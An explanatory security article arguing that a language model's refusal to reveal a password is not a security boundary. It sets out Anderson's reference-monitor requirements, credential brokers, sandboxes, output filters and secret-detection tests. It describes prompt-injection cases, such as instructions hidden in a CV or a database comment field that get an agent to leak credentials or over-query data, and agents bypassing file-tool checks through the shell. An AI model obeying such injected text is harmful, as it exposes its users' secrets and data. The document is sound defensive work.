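# Why a language model's warning or refusal to repeat a secret is not a security boundary

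## What a security boundary is, and what a warning or refusal does instead

In computer security, a secret (or credential) is a value that grants access to whoever holds it. Passwords are the most familiar example. Programs also use API keys and access tokens, which one service presents to another, and private keys, which prove an identity cryptographically. A stolen secret generally works as well for the thief as for the owner, because the system granting access checks the value and not the person using it.

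Large language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants, often encounter secrets such as passwords and keys. When a user pastes a password into a chat, the model may warn that the password is no longer safe. When a developer tells a model to keep a key confidential, the model may decline to repeat it. These warnings and refusals prevent accidents, but they are model-side behaviour, meaning that they happen only if the model produces them, and security engineers require more than that from a security boundary.

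### A password in a configuration file

*Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang et al., 2026) describes a language model as a function that takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and returns a probability for each token that might come next. Other software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The text the model works from at each step is its context window, which can hold instructions, conversation, files and the results of earlier actions. The system prompt is the part a developer writes in advance and puts before the user's messages, for instance to give the model a role and a list of subjects to avoid.

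An agent is a model with tools. When the model outputs a tool call, the surrounding software runs it, adds the result to the context window and lets the model continue. Coding agents such as Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI read and write files on a developer's machine, run commands and fetch web pages. Li and colleagues point out that, by default, these agents act with the full authority of the person who started them.

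Suppose a developer asks a coding agent how many of a company's customers placed an order last month. The answer is in the customer database, which requires a password stored in a configuration file in the project folder. The agent opens the file to find out how to connect. The file tool returns the whole file as text, so the password enters the context window along with the database's address. The agent then writes a command that contains the password, and the database accepts the password and returns the number.

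Nothing has gone wrong yet, but the password is now part of the text the model uses to produce everything it does next, whether that is a reply to the developer, a note in a log or a request to a website. An attacker can try to get the password through prompt injection, which is text that gets a model to follow the attacker's instructions. The injection is direct when the attacker types it to the model and indirect when it arrives in a document, a web page or a tool result. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published in December 2025, gives the example of a job applicant who hides an instruction in a CV for a recruiter's model to read. An attacker could put the same kind of text in the customer database through a comment field that any customer can fill in.

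### What a boundary requires

Microsoft publishes the criteria it uses to decide whether a flaw in Windows deserves a security update. They define a security boundary as a separation between the code and data of "security domains with different levels of trust". The standard example is the boundary between the kernel (the core of the operating system) and ordinary programs. Another boundary keeps one user from reading or changing another user's data without authorisation. Microsoft treats a component as a boundary only if it has explicitly named it as one.

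The same document separately lists "defense-in-depth" features, which add protection but have limits by design. One is User Account Control, the Windows dialog that asks for consent before a system-wide change. If someone finds a way around that dialog, Microsoft does not by default issue a security update, because it reasons that the attacker still needs a flaw in a real boundary or some other technique, such as deceiving the user. A model's warning has much in common with that dialog.

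For a system that includes a language model, a workable definition of a security boundary is a separation between parties with different rights that a mechanism enforces regardless of what either party says or intends. In the example, the developer has the right to query the database, but the customer who filled in the comment field does not, even though both parties' words reach the same model.

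The classic account of such a mechanism comes from a study for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, assumed that a legitimate user of the machine might be hostile. The designers of commercial systems had assumed a benign environment, so their controls contained accidents and little else. Anderson proposed a reference monitor, which stands between every program and everything the program might use, and checks each reference against a list of what the user behind it may do. A mechanism of this kind has to meet three requirements:

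- The system always invokes it. Any program that escapes the check becomes part of the security apparatus and needs the same scrutiny.
- Nobody can tamper with it.
- It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely, since otherwise they cannot know that it works in every case.

Anderson applied these requirements to the Honeywell 635 computer and its GCOS III operating system. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, which made it a kind of reference monitor. But most of the operating system ran with that check suspended, even when it was working on a user's behalf, so the machine failed the first requirement. The operating system itself did not qualify as the monitor either, because at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions it was far too large to verify. Nor was the system tamperproof, since several teams had already broken in.

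Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, turned the first requirement into a general design principle called complete mediation, under which the system checks every access to every object for authority. This requires a foolproof way to identify the source of each request. They paired complete mediation with fail-safe defaults, under which the system denies access unless a rule grants it. The default is denial because a faulty rule for granting access tends to lock out a legitimate user, who complains, whereas a faulty rule for refusing access tends to let someone in, and nobody may notice.

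### A warning and a refusal under the same test

The model produces a warning if it recognises the value as a secret and goes on to mention it; no separate step in the system triggers one. By then, the file tool has already put the password into the context window. The access that needed a check, in Saltzer and Schroeder's sense, was the reading of the file. The warning did not mediate that access, though it can still usefully prompt the developer to change the password.

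A refusal does slightly better here because it comes before the harm it is meant to prevent. But it covers only what the model writes when it interprets a request as asking for the secret. The agent can also pass on the password in a command or a file, which may never trigger a refusal. Even ordinary software checks leave similar gaps when they are put in the wrong place. Li and colleagues tested the three coding agents named above and found that an agent could use the command line to make a file write that the file tool had blocked, because the check applied to that one tool and not to the whole process.

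A refusal most clearly fails the requirement that a security boundary resist tampering. The model processes the developer's instruction to keep the password confidential and the attacker's text together in one context window, so the attacker can tamper with the refusal just by supplying input. David C contrasts this with SQL injection, an older attack in which text from a web form runs as a database command. Developers can prevent that attack with parameterised queries, which make the database engine treat the text as data whatever it contains. A language model only predicts the next token and has no such distinction to enforce. Training can teach it to prioritise the developer's instructions, and marking outside text as data makes attacks harder, but David C thinks it very possible that nobody will ever eliminate prompt injection the way parameterised queries eliminate SQL injection. He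 calls a model an "inherently confusable deputy", after the old confused deputy problem, in which someone with fewer rights gets a privileged program to misuse its privileges.

The last requirement is that the mechanism be small enough to check, and Anderson had given up on checking 300,000 program instructions. An instruction never to reveal the password is only one line long, but the mechanism that applies it is the entire model, with billions of numerical parameters. No one can check the model's behaviour on every possible input.

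Li and colleagues also conclude that rules in a prompt, in general, meet none of Anderson's requirements. They argue this from how the systems work. In their experiments, they tested whether a given boundary holds at all and did not measure how often an attack gets past one.

A model that warns a developer about a password in a file they are about to publish is preventing a mistake, perhaps a serious one. Saltzer and Schroeder described this kind of feature in 1975. Many computers of the time had no protection against a determined user but did have features to prevent mistakes, and those features could be good enough that any remaining breach was probably deliberate. Saltzer and Schroeder still held that "it would be a mistake to claim that such systems provide any security".

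The real boundary in the example is the database's own login. It applies the same check to every connection, and no wording can change that. But the check only compares passwords. Anderson stated explicitly that the reference monitor presupposes reliable identification of users and does not supply it. Anyone who obtains the password gets through as if they were entitled to, so the whole arrangement depends on keeping that password secret.

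### The system prompt as a hiding place and as a rulebook

Developers sometimes put a credential in the system prompt, with an instruction not to disclose it. OWASP, a non-profit community that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, advises developers not to consider the system prompt a secret or use it as a security control. This advice appears in *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage*, an entry in OWASP's 2025 list for language-model applications.

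Storing a secret in a prompt and relying on the model to enforce a rule are two different mistakes. If the prompt holds the credentials for a tool, an attacker who extracts the prompt can use them elsewhere, so they should be kept in a system that the model does not directly access. OWASP illustrates the second mistake with a bank's chatbot whose prompt gives a transaction limit of $5,000 a day. The danger is that the application relies on the model to enforce the limit, when the bank's own software should check every transaction. A customer gains little from learning the figure itself. Keeping the prompt secret would not fix the design, because an attacker can work out most of the rules by sending requests and watching the answers.

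According to the OWASP entry, training a model not to reveal its prompt can be effective but "is not a guarantee". OWASP prefers an independent system that inspects the output, such as an output filter, and wants authorisation and privilege separation to be handled outside the model by a deterministic, auditable process.

OWASP (2026) released a new edition in September 2026, after weighing its experts' rankings against thousands of real incidents. According to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*, the entry is now called hidden context exposure and covers any context that users do not normally see and an attacker can read back. SecureFlag, a security training company, counts retrieved documents and tool descriptions as such context. The wider scope suits agents because, in the database example, the password arrives through the file tool and the system prompt contains nothing sensitive. The new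 edition also, in effect, gives up on the model as a barrier to prompt injection. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, it advises designers to assume that an attacker will eventually get past the model's instructions, and to limit what the model may do and what its outputs can reach.

### "Usually refuses" and "cannot disclose"

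OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that attackers who target ChatGPT most often try to make it send secret information from a conversation to a third party. In most of the cases OpenAI knows of, the model refuses because of its safety training. For the remaining cases, OpenAI built a separate mechanism that detects when ChatGPT is about to send information from the conversation to a third party, then either blocks the transmission or shows the user what would be sent and asks for confirmation.

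OpenAI's finding about refusals is a claim about frequency in the attacks that OpenAI has seen, and it supports a prediction about similar ones. The claim that a model "cannot disclose" a secret covers every possible input, including those nobody has tried. The difference matters because an attacker chooses the input and can try again with another. If a model disclosed a password on 1 per cent of attempts, and the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one disclosure in *n* attempts would be 1 − 0.99ⁿ, or about 63 per cent after 100 attempts and over 99 per cent after 500. Real attempts are not independent. Repeating a failed request may achieve nothing, while an attacker who learns from each refusal may need far fewer attempts than the formula suggests.

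More testing does not prove that a system is secure. By 1972 the Air Force had experience with "tiger teams", groups of specialists who tried to break into systems. Anderson observed that these teams could reveal flaws, but that a failed attempt left the system's security unknown. Saltzer and Schroeder attributed the difficulty to the goal of preventing all unauthorised use. This is a negative requirement, so proving that a system meets it requires showing that every threat has been anticipated.

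A claim that something cannot happen has to rest on how the system is built. The simplest basis is that the model never had the secret, which a credential broker ensures by holding the secret and adding it to approved requests. Another is a monitor around the agent. *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (2026) defines one as a deterministic function that takes the action the agent is attempting and the record of what has happened so far, then returns "allow" if the rules admit the action and "deny" if they do not. The paper proves that the actions carried out always satisfy the rules, however the model behaves, provided that the monitor intercepts every action and identifies it correctly. An engineer can check those two assumptions, but no one can check an assumption that the model will refuse.

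A deterministic control is a rule in ordinary software that gives the same decision for the same input and that argument can't change. A probabilistic judgment is a model's decision, which is right with some frequency and can change with wording, context or chance. Repeatability alone doesn't distinguish the two, because a developer can turn off the randomness in how a model chooses tokens. The model will then largely repeat itself on identical input, but a reworded request may still get a different answer. Deterministic rules can also be wrong, and Microsoft issues updates for its security boundaries because they have flaws too. But a flaw in a boundary is a defect that someone can find and fix, after which the same attack no longer works, while a model that refuses 99 requests and grants the hundredth may have no such defect to find.

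A model and fixed software can divide a task between them. O'Reilly's *Beyond Prompt Injection* gives the example of an email asking a company to pay a supplier's outstanding balance. A model reads the email and proposes an amount, because only a model can interpret free text. Fixed software then checks the amount against the spending limit, the register of suppliers and the balance in the company's own records, and ignores any figure in the email. With the customer database, the model could write the query while fixed software determines which account runs it and where the result may go.

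Many systems have no such division, and protecting the password depends on the model's judgment at every stage. That judgment can go wrong in four ways. The model may miss the password because the format is unfamiliar. It may misread the context and mistake a live password for a placeholder, or a public channel for a private one. Untrusted text, such as the customer's comment, may manipulate it. After the password leaks, the model may also propose the wrong remedy, such as deleting the line from the configuration file while the database still accepts the old password.

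## Keeping the secret out of the model's reach

In the database example, the agent had to log in to the database, but the model needed only the number that the query returned, not the password. The result of using a secret is usually all the model needs, so a designer should ask whether the model needs the value itself before protecting the secret in any other way.

Developers often give the model the secret anyway. In *Want AI Agents That Don't Spill Secrets?*, Auth0, which sells login software, gives the example of an assistant that sends push notifications through a service that requires a key. The developer makes the key a parameter that the model must fill in when it calls the tool, so the key has to go in the system prompt. Auth0's remedy is to remove that parameter. The model then decides whom to notify and what to say, while ordinary code fetches the key and makes the call. Because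 the model never receives the key, it doesn't need to be told to keep it confidential.

Auth0 adds that the key can stay on the same machine as the agent, even in the same process, as long as it never enters the context window. That works for an assistant whose only tool sends notifications, but not for a coding agent, which can run commands. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026), which describes the security of the company's automated coding workflows, points out that a manipulated agent with a command line can find credentials in configuration files, logs and the records Linux keeps about running programs. To keep a secret out of such an agent's context window, the designer must keep it from every tool the agent can use.

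### A broker for the customer database

Suppose the company sets up a credential broker for the customer database, running as a program separate from the agent. An administrator first rotates the password, since the old one has already been in a context window, and stores the new one only in the broker, under the name "orders". The configuration file now contains that name and no password. When the developer asks for the number again, the request goes through these steps:

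1. The agent sends the broker the name "orders" and the query it wants to run.
2. The broker identifies the session that sent the request and checks whether that session may use the connection.
3. The broker looks up the database's address in its own records. The agent does not supply the address, so nothing in the context window can change where the password goes.
4. The broker checks the query against fixed rules, for instance that it only reads data.
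5. The broker logs in to the database with the password and runs the query.
6. The broker returns the result to the agent, after removing any connection details from error messages.

The context window now contains a name, a query and a number. Text in a customer's comment may still manipulate the model, but the model can't disclose a password it never received. Anthropic, which develops Claude Code, makes the same point about sandboxes, the restricted environments in which agents run. If credentials never enter the sandbox, they can't leak from it through the actions of a user, an attacker or a model that finds an unexpected way to finish its task.

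Several companies already ship something similar, mostly for web requests rather than database logins. In Docker's sandboxes, a proxy outside the sandbox checks whether an outgoing request matches a service declared in advance, then chooses which header to write and its value. The agent sees only a stand-in for the secret. GitHub hides even the key that an agent uses to reach its own language model. Its coding agents still need the compilers and other tools on the host, so GitHub gives them read-only access to the host's files and covers selected directories with empty ones. GitHub describes this as a compromise between security and usefulness.

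Many tools still rely on the older method of fixed credentials. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source servers for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools. Of these servers, 88 per cent require credentials and 53 per cent rely on fixed API keys or personal access tokens. Only 8.5 per cent use OAuth, a protocol in which a service issues limited tokens for a particular purpose.

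### Sixteen probes of a commercial broker

In *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026) tested Corvic Security Vault, a broker built by their employer, Corvic AI. Code written by an agent receives only the names of connectors, each of which stands for one outside service and its credential. On 27 September 2026, they ran two experiments inside the product's sandbox, each with a single connector, and wrote down the expected outcome of every probe beforehand.

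One experiment with a GitHub connector used a request for the logged-in user's name as a positive control. The request succeeded although the code supplied no credential, so the vault must have added one. The negative controls checked for the credential where it should not appear. Echo services, which send back whatever request they receive, returned no trace of it, and OpenAI's API returned a missing-authentication error. The positive control matters because a sandbox with no network access would also leak nothing.

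Other probes searched the sandbox itself. Its 20 environment variables, settings that programs inherit when they start, contained nothing that looked like a secret. None of the 12 common locations for credential files existed. Two internal addresses where cloud providers give credentials to their own machines did not respond. All 16 scored probes across the two experiments met their expected security outcomes.

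The other experiment used a connector for FRED, an economic data service run by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, and the authorised call failed. The connector's configuration put the key in a header, but FRED expects it as a request parameter. Kenney and colleagues count this as a functional failure with a secure outcome, because no key leaked. The failure makes that experiment's other results less informative, because the experiment didn't show the vault supplying a working credential.

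Sixteen probes by the product's own makers can't establish how often it fails, and Kenney and colleagues don't claim they do. They did not test redirects, a permitted service that had turned hostile, or a standard set of prompt-injection attacks. But the case for a broker depends on where the secret is kept, not on a pass rate, and the probes are modest evidence that this product keeps the secret where its makers say it does.

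### Misusing access without the password

Kenney and colleagues also scored eight threats before and after the vault was introduced. Each score multiplies a likelihood from 1 to 5 by an impact from 1 to 5, so the maximum is 25. The scores are the authors' judgments, not measurements.

| Threat | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Secret pasted into a prompt | 25 | 4 |
| Indirect prompt injection | 25 | 12 |
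| Credential sent to the wrong service | 20 | 4 |
| Credential found in the agent's environment | 20 | 4 |
| Connector with too many privileges | 20 | 15 |
| Reuse of a long-lived token | 20 | 8 |
| Leak through logs or error messages | 16 | 8 |
| Misconfigured connector | 9 | 6 |

The drop for pasted secrets looks optimistic. A vault gives users a better option, but it can't stop anyone from typing a key into a chat, and the paper's deployment advice has a separate step for detecting and blocking pasted keys. The small drop for connectors with too many privileges is more plausible, because a stored credential that can delete records can still delete them when a broker presents it.

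In the database example, the instruction hidden in the customer's comment can no longer expose the password, but it might get the agent to request every customer's home address. The broker runs that query because it comes from a permitted session, uses a permitted connection and only reads data.

Ganesan examined five incidents from 2025 and 2026 that involved coding agents or developers' credentials, and identified four kinds of failure in them:

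- Ambient bearer secrets. The agent and other programs on the machine can read the credential, and it works for anyone who copies it. In one of the incidents, malicious software packages collected 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developers' machines, and used AI tools already installed there to search for them.
- In-agent controls. Safeguards run inside the process they are meant to constrain, so text that subverts the agent can subvert them too.
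- Over-broad scope. The credential permits far more than the task requires, and for far longer.
- Missing attribution. The service cannot distinguish the agent's actions from its owner's, and nothing links an action to the person who authorised it.

According to Ganesan, vaults and proxies solve only part of the problem of ambient secrets. They keep the secret away from the model, but anyone who stole it from the vault could still use it.

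### Narrower credentials, fewer destinations and outside approval

The most direct way to stop the request for home addresses is to use a database account with fewer permissions. If the account behind "orders" can read only customer numbers and order dates, the agent can still answer the developer's question, but the database will reject requests for anything else. Saltzer and Schroeder called this principle least privilege. GitHub's *Secrets*, a guide to storing credentials for automated jobs, applies it by recommending a service account instead of personal credentials, with read-only access where that is enough.

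Short-lived credentials limit the damage from theft. A token that expires in ten minutes is useless to someone who finds it in a log the next day, but it doesn't stop an attacker who uses it before it expires. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) describes a broker that issues such tokens to agents. Each time an agent delegates a task to another, the broker issues a new token with the same permissions or fewer. It signs the tokens with a key that only it holds, so an agent can't forge one or remove a restriction. Every tool call goes through the broker, which checks the signature and the restrictions without consulting a model.

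The paper compared this broker with a default setup on four threats, including a stolen token and a compromised agent further down the chain. The broker blocked all four, while the default setup blocked none. With four scenarios, all chosen by the broker's designers, the test checks the broker's logic more than it measures security in use. But the broker is only about 160 lines of Python, short enough for people to examine in full, as Anderson required. The operating system and Python interpreter it runs on are much larger.

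A destination allow-list controls where the agent can send data. *Caging the Agents* (2026), a security design for AI agents in healthcare, puts a small proxy beside each agent to hold its keys. The proxy also limits where the agent can send requests, how many it can send and how large they can be. An attacker who takes over the agent can use the proxy within those limits but cannot steal the keys. The paper reports that the designers had earlier audited their agents and found credentials in start-up scripts, configuration files that any user could read, and the agents' working folders.

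The entries on the list of allowed domains have to be narrow. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*, a guide to restricting the commands that Claude Code runs, warns that allowing a broad domain such as github.com can let data out. An attacker can have an account there too. The guide also notes that the built-in proxy relies on the hostname a program gives and does not inspect encrypted traffic, so a program may be able to hide its real destination.

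For actions that are hard to undo, a designer can require a person's approval and have software outside the model enforce it. In Ganesan's design, a separate program holds the agent's keys and sends a summary of the proposed action to the owner's device. The owner's digital signature covers only that action, so nobody can reuse it for another, and it records who authorised what. Ganesan has not yet built the full system and acknowledges that people who receive many requests may stop reading them.

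GitHub reduces the need for approvals by letting the agent read a project but only queue its edits while it runs. After the agent exits, fixed software checks the type, number and content of the queued edits. The software might, for instance, allow no more than three pull requests (proposed code changes) per run. These checks address harm that requires no secret, such as flooding a project with pointless requests.

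### Ignore files and file permissions

Some developers leave the password in the project folder and tell the agent not to open the file. According to Anthropic's permissions documentation, such instructions influence what the model tries to do but don't change what Claude Code allows.

An ignore file, which lists files that the agent should not see, gives stronger protection because software enforces it. Docker's *Ignoring files* describes a version that hides the listed files from searches and blocks the agent from opening them, even if it spells the path differently. But the rule applies only to the agent's file tools. An agent that can run shell commands can still read the files, and Docker warns that the feature "is not a sandbox". Cursor is a code editor with a built-in agent, and its *Ignore files* gives a similar warning about terminal commands and MCP tools. Li and colleagues found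 the same gap for writing files.

An ignore file can also have no effect. Auth0 advises developers to keep using ignore files as an extra precaution and lists .claudeignore as an example. According to Anthropic's current documentation, Claude Code does not act on that file, and developers should write "deny" rules instead. Those rules cover the built-in file tools and the common shell commands that Claude Code recognises, but not a script that opens the file directly.

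File permissions are stronger because the operating system checks every attempt to open a file, whichever program makes it. However, permissions distinguish between user accounts, and a coding agent normally runs under the developer's account, so it can read any file the developer can. To keep a secret from the agent with permissions, the designer has to run the agent under a separate account, or in a container or sandbox with its own rules.

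Anthropic's sandbox for Claude Code applies such rules to shell commands and every program they start, whatever command the model chose. By default, though, commands can read almost the entire computer, including the usual locations of credential files, and they inherit any credentials in environment variables. If the sandbox cannot start, Claude Code by default shows a warning and runs the commands without it. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults would require the opposite in each case. Administrators can change all of these settings, but they also need the deny rules, because Claude Code's own file tools do not run inside the sandbox.

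Research on coding agents has focused on weaker protections. Jha, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy*, surveyed 142 studies and concluded that most proposed defences rely on a model's judgment. They list enforceable limits on an agent's authority as an open problem.

### Checking the output for known secrets

If a secret may have reached the model, an output filter can check the model's answers. The simplest filter keeps a list of known secrets, searches each answer for exact copies, and blocks the answer or blanks out the value if it finds one. This check is deterministic and reliably catches a password that the model prints unchanged. It works badly for passwords that are also ordinary words, because it blanks out the ordinary uses too.

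The filter compares characters, so it can miss a password that appears in a different form. GitHub removes stored secrets from the logs of automated jobs by looking for exact copies and for common encodings such as Base64, a standard way of writing data as plain characters. It warns that this "is not guaranteed", because there are many ways to transform a value. It also advises against storing a block of structured data as one secret, because a log may show just one field, which would not match the whole block.

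A language model's output is harder to filter than logs because the model can rewrite text on request. It might encode the password, split it across several answers or describe it in words, and an exact-match filter would miss all of these. An attacker who manipulates the model can therefore influence the form the secret takes, and can try another form if the filter blocks the first.

A filter also covers only the channel where it is installed. One that checks the agent's chat replies does not check web requests, log entries or files that the agent publishes. GitHub notes that a manipulated agent could encode a secret in a public comment or pull request, so its workflows check those for secrets before publishing them, though that check, too, can remove only what it recognises.

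### Replacing secrets before the model receives them

Secrets can appear in unexpected places. *SlotGuard* (Xia and Park, 2026) gives the example of a command that lists the programs running on a machine. One program had an access key in its start-up command, so the key appeared in the list, which the agent added to its conversation with the model. A broker would not have helped, because it protects only the credentials someone has put into it.

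Xia and Park's system, SlotGuard, runs on the user's machine and rewrites text before it goes to the company that hosts the model. When it detects a secret, it generates a random value in the same format, records the pair in a table and sends the random value instead. If the model later writes a command that contains the substitute, SlotGuard puts the real value back on the user's machine just before the command runs, so the command works even though the model never received the secret.

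The substitute has the same format as the original because a bare label such as "API_KEY" can lead the model to conclude that the key is missing, or to write a command that no longer works. Xia and Park tested four models on 200 tasks. The success rate was 93.5 to 100 per cent with the original text and 89.5 to 100 per cent with SlotGuard, but it fell to 2.5 per cent for every model when generic labels replaced the sensitive text. These results are not for credentials alone, because SlotGuard also disguises file paths and names.

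The leak test used 852 credentials planted in 200 artificial sessions. Substitution alone left 23.5 per cent of them exposed. These were the 200 credentials that appeared in separate pieces, which a search for whole values easily misses. SlotGuard also keeps a record that links each secret to its fragments and variants, and with this record it exposed none of the 852.

These secrets were planted in artificial text, and nobody actively tried to reconstruct them. SlotGuard also has a narrower purpose than a broker. It is meant to keep secrets from the company that hosts the model, and Xia and Park say it cannot stop prompt injection from sending data elsewhere. It restores the real value when a command needs it, so a manipulated command could carry that value to an attacker. SlotGuard can also only replace secrets it recognises. It looks for them with pattern-matching rules and, optionally,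 a small language model, and Xia and Park do not guarantee that these will find every secret.

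## Recognising a secret: missed formats and mistaken placeholders

A tool that removes secrets from text, or a model that warns about them, first has to recognise them. This is difficult because a secret has no distinguishing mark. A password can be an ordinary word, and a string that looks like a key can be a file's fingerprint or a sample copied from a manual.

A detector's recall is the share of real secrets that it finds, and its precision is the share of the strings it flags that are real secrets. Suppose a project folder contains 100 secrets and a detector flags 90 strings, 72 of them secrets. Its recall is 72/100, or 0.72, and its precision is 72/90, or 0.80. It has missed 28 secrets and raised 18 false alarms. Precision also depends on how many harmless lookalikes the folder contains. With twice as many, the same detector would raise about 36 false alarms, and its precision would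 fall to 0.67 with no change in recall.

### Known formats, randomness and surrounding words

Many services issue keys in a recognisable format, often with a fixed prefix, so software can find them by matching a pattern. *SecretSifter* (Gorijala, 2026) describes a detector for web applications that has 134 such rules, covering GitHub, Amazon Web Services, Stripe and others. Another 52 rules also require a related keyword nearby, because the format alone is weak evidence of a key. For example, a key for Microsoft's Azure API Management service consists of 32 hexadecimal characters, and so do many file fingerprints.

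For secrets with no known format, a detector can measure how random a string looks. The usual measure is Shannon entropy, H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ is the fraction of the string made up of the i-th distinct character. A string of one repeated character scores 0, and a string of *n* different characters scores log₂ *n*, the maximum for its length.

SecretSifter's default threshold is 3.5. The password "sunflower7" has ten different characters, so it scores log₂ 10, or 3.32, the highest possible score for a ten-character password. A string needs at least 12 characters to reach 3.5, so a detector that used only this measure would miss every shorter password, even a randomly generated one.

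A string can also score high without being a secret. Tools that package web applications add many random-looking fingerprints and identifiers to them. In Gorijala's tests, a pattern-matching tool called SecretFinder found 63 secrets and raised 1,402 false alarms, a precision of 4.3 per cent. SecretSifter avoids many of these errors by filtering out placeholders and ignoring more than 90 field names that tend to cause false alarms.

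Language models can also use the meaning of the surrounding words to recognise a secret. *You Have Been LaTeXpOsEd* (Dubniczky, Borsos and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a comment that states the user name and credential for a code repository in a plain English sentence. The credential matches no service's format, but anyone who reads the sentence knows what it is.

### A password typed into a command

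In the database example, before the company set up its broker, the agent wrote a command that contained the password. Claude Code asks the developer before it runs most commands, and the developer can answer "Yes, and don't ask again". According to Anthropic's documentation, the first such approval in a project creates a settings file in the project folder. If the approval covers one exact command, the file records that command in full, including any password in it.

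Claude Code configures Git, the software that tracks changes to a project, to ignore this file, but only in the developer's personal settings on that computer. Copies of the project on other machines therefore lack the exclusion. In November 2026, iTnews reported that the security company Apiiro had found 104,185 copies of the file in public GitHub projects. Of these, 1,122 contained at least one real secret, and together they held 1,379 distinct secrets, including 379 database passwords.

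Two widely used pattern-based scanners each missed more than 40 per cent of the 1,122 files. Gitleaks flagged 564 and TruffleHog flagged 643, but they had only 300 of those files in common, and both missed 215.

These figures may understate the problem because they count files, and a scanner that flags a file for one secret may miss another in it. They also leave out any secret that Apiiro failed to recognise. However, Apiiro did not test whether the credentials still worked, although one organisation it notified confirmed that its key did.

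According to Apiiro, quoted in Cybernews' *Thousands of secrets are slipping into GitHub through AI coding agents*, scanners look for a service's prefix or a long random string, so they can miss a password typed after an option such as `mysql -p` because it is "an ordinary word in an ordinary command line". GitGuardian (2025), which sells secret detection, reported that secrets without a standard format made up more than half of the leaks it detected on public GitHub in 2024.

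Unusual syntax can also hide a secret. In Xia and Park's example of a key in a list of running programs, the start-up command used a shell expression that means "use the existing value of this variable or, if there is none, use the following", and the key was the fallback value. They point out that a scanner can easily miss the key if it looks only for a name, an equals sign and then the key, or if it recognises only particular services' formats. SlotGuard has a rule for this syntax.

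Once someone knows about such a gap, a new rule can close it. In *Secrets That Survive Everything*, Gorijala (2026) added six rules to TruffleHog, and its recall on 129 credentials from web applications rose from 7.0 to 49.6 per cent. That is close to a best case, because Gorijala chose the rules to match the most common kinds of credential in that collection.

A rule can also stop this particular leak without recognising the secret. GitLab's *How to prevent leaks from Claude Code's 'Don't ask again' file* describes one that rejects any upload that adds a file with that name, whatever the file contains. The rule checks only newly added files, so developers first have to remove the copies their projects already track.

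Apiiro's findings are weaker evidence of how well the model itself recognises secrets. Cybernews reports that Claude co-authored a saved change to the settings file in 539 of 1,105 affected projects, so in nearly half of them the agent did not keep the secret out. But an agent can save a file without reading it, and a search of public projects can't count the cases where a warning kept a file private.

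### OpenAI's Privacy Filter

*Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter* (de Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, 2026) gives detailed figures for a small, non-conversational model that uses context to look for secrets. The model reads a text in one pass and assigns each token to one of eight categories of private data, or to none. One category, "secret", covers API keys, passwords and other credentials. The model has 1.5 billion parameters but uses only 50 million for any one token, so it can run on a laptop and remove secrets before the text leaves the machine.

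OpenAI tested it on CredData, a collection of code in which people had labelled the real credentials. The detector found 96.5% of the secrets (recall 0.965), but a quarter of the strings it flagged were harmless (precision 0.75).

For another test, OpenAI used its larger models to write short English sentences that each contained a piece of private data. Some had a clue just before the value, such as "This is my home landline number", some had the clue just after it, and some had only the value. For secrets, the position of the clue made a large difference:

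| Test | Recall for secrets | Missed per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Program code (CredData) | 0.965 | 35 |
| Sentence with the clue before the secret | 0.708 | 292 |
| Sentence with the clue after the secret | 0.416 | 584 |
| Secret with no clue | 0.361 | 639 |

The result for code may be better partly because code usually puts a variable's name before its value. OpenAI also trained the model to distinguish real from fake secrets in software. The last row is closest to someone pasting a bare password into a chat.

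The figure of 35 is approximate because the recall for CredData counts tokens, not whole secrets. A private key can be hundreds of tokens long, while a password may be only a few. If a detector finds ten 400-token keys and misses 40 four-token passwords, it has found 4,000 of 4,160 tokens, a recall of 0.96, but missed 40 of the 50 secrets. OpenAI also scored the model on exact matches with whole secrets, using F1, which combines recall and precision. F1 was 0.842 for tokens and 0.617 for whole secrets. Some of that difference comes from secrets the model found but whose beginning or end it misplaced.

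The synthetic test results also need caution. Precision for secrets was at least 0.987, but every example contained private data, so the model had little harmless text to flag by mistake. The model card also gives two overall recall figures, 0.863 and 0.956, in separate tables for what appear to be the same 1,181 English sentences, and does not explain the difference. Even so, the drop from 0.708 to 0.361 is large enough to take seriously.

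Other tests changed how the private data was written, and their results cover all types of private data, not just secrets. Recall was 0.631 on 270 examples with extra or unusual spaces, 0.674 when digits appeared as words, and 0.812 when line breaks split the value. A person might write a password in any of these ways without trying to hide it, for example by copying it from an oddly formatted document.

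The model also had difficulty with delayed references, such as when a user announces that "marigold" will stand for an account number but gives the number only much later in the conversation. Recall fell as the distance between the two grew. De Bourcy and colleagues think that the training data contained too few such examples. The model's design may also contribute. In each of its eight layers, a token can draw on only the 128 tokens on either side, so across all eight, a definition more than about 1,000 tokens away cannot affect the result.

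De Bourcy and colleagues warn that the model may miss new credential formats, project-specific tokens, and secrets split up by the surrounding syntax. They say it may also flag harmless random strings, placeholders, fingerprints and sample credentials. They recommend testing it on an organisation's own text and training it further if necessary. Further training on a tenth of the examples in a set of medical and legal questions raised F1 from 0.545 to 0.962, but that test did not include secrets.

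### How larger models perform

Privacy Filter is a small, specialised model, so its results are weak evidence about the large models behind chatbots and coding agents. Dubniczky and colleagues tested 25 general-purpose models on synthetic comments mixed into real comments from scientific papers. The comments contained 50 credentials. Thirteen models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, found all 50, while TruffleHog found four.

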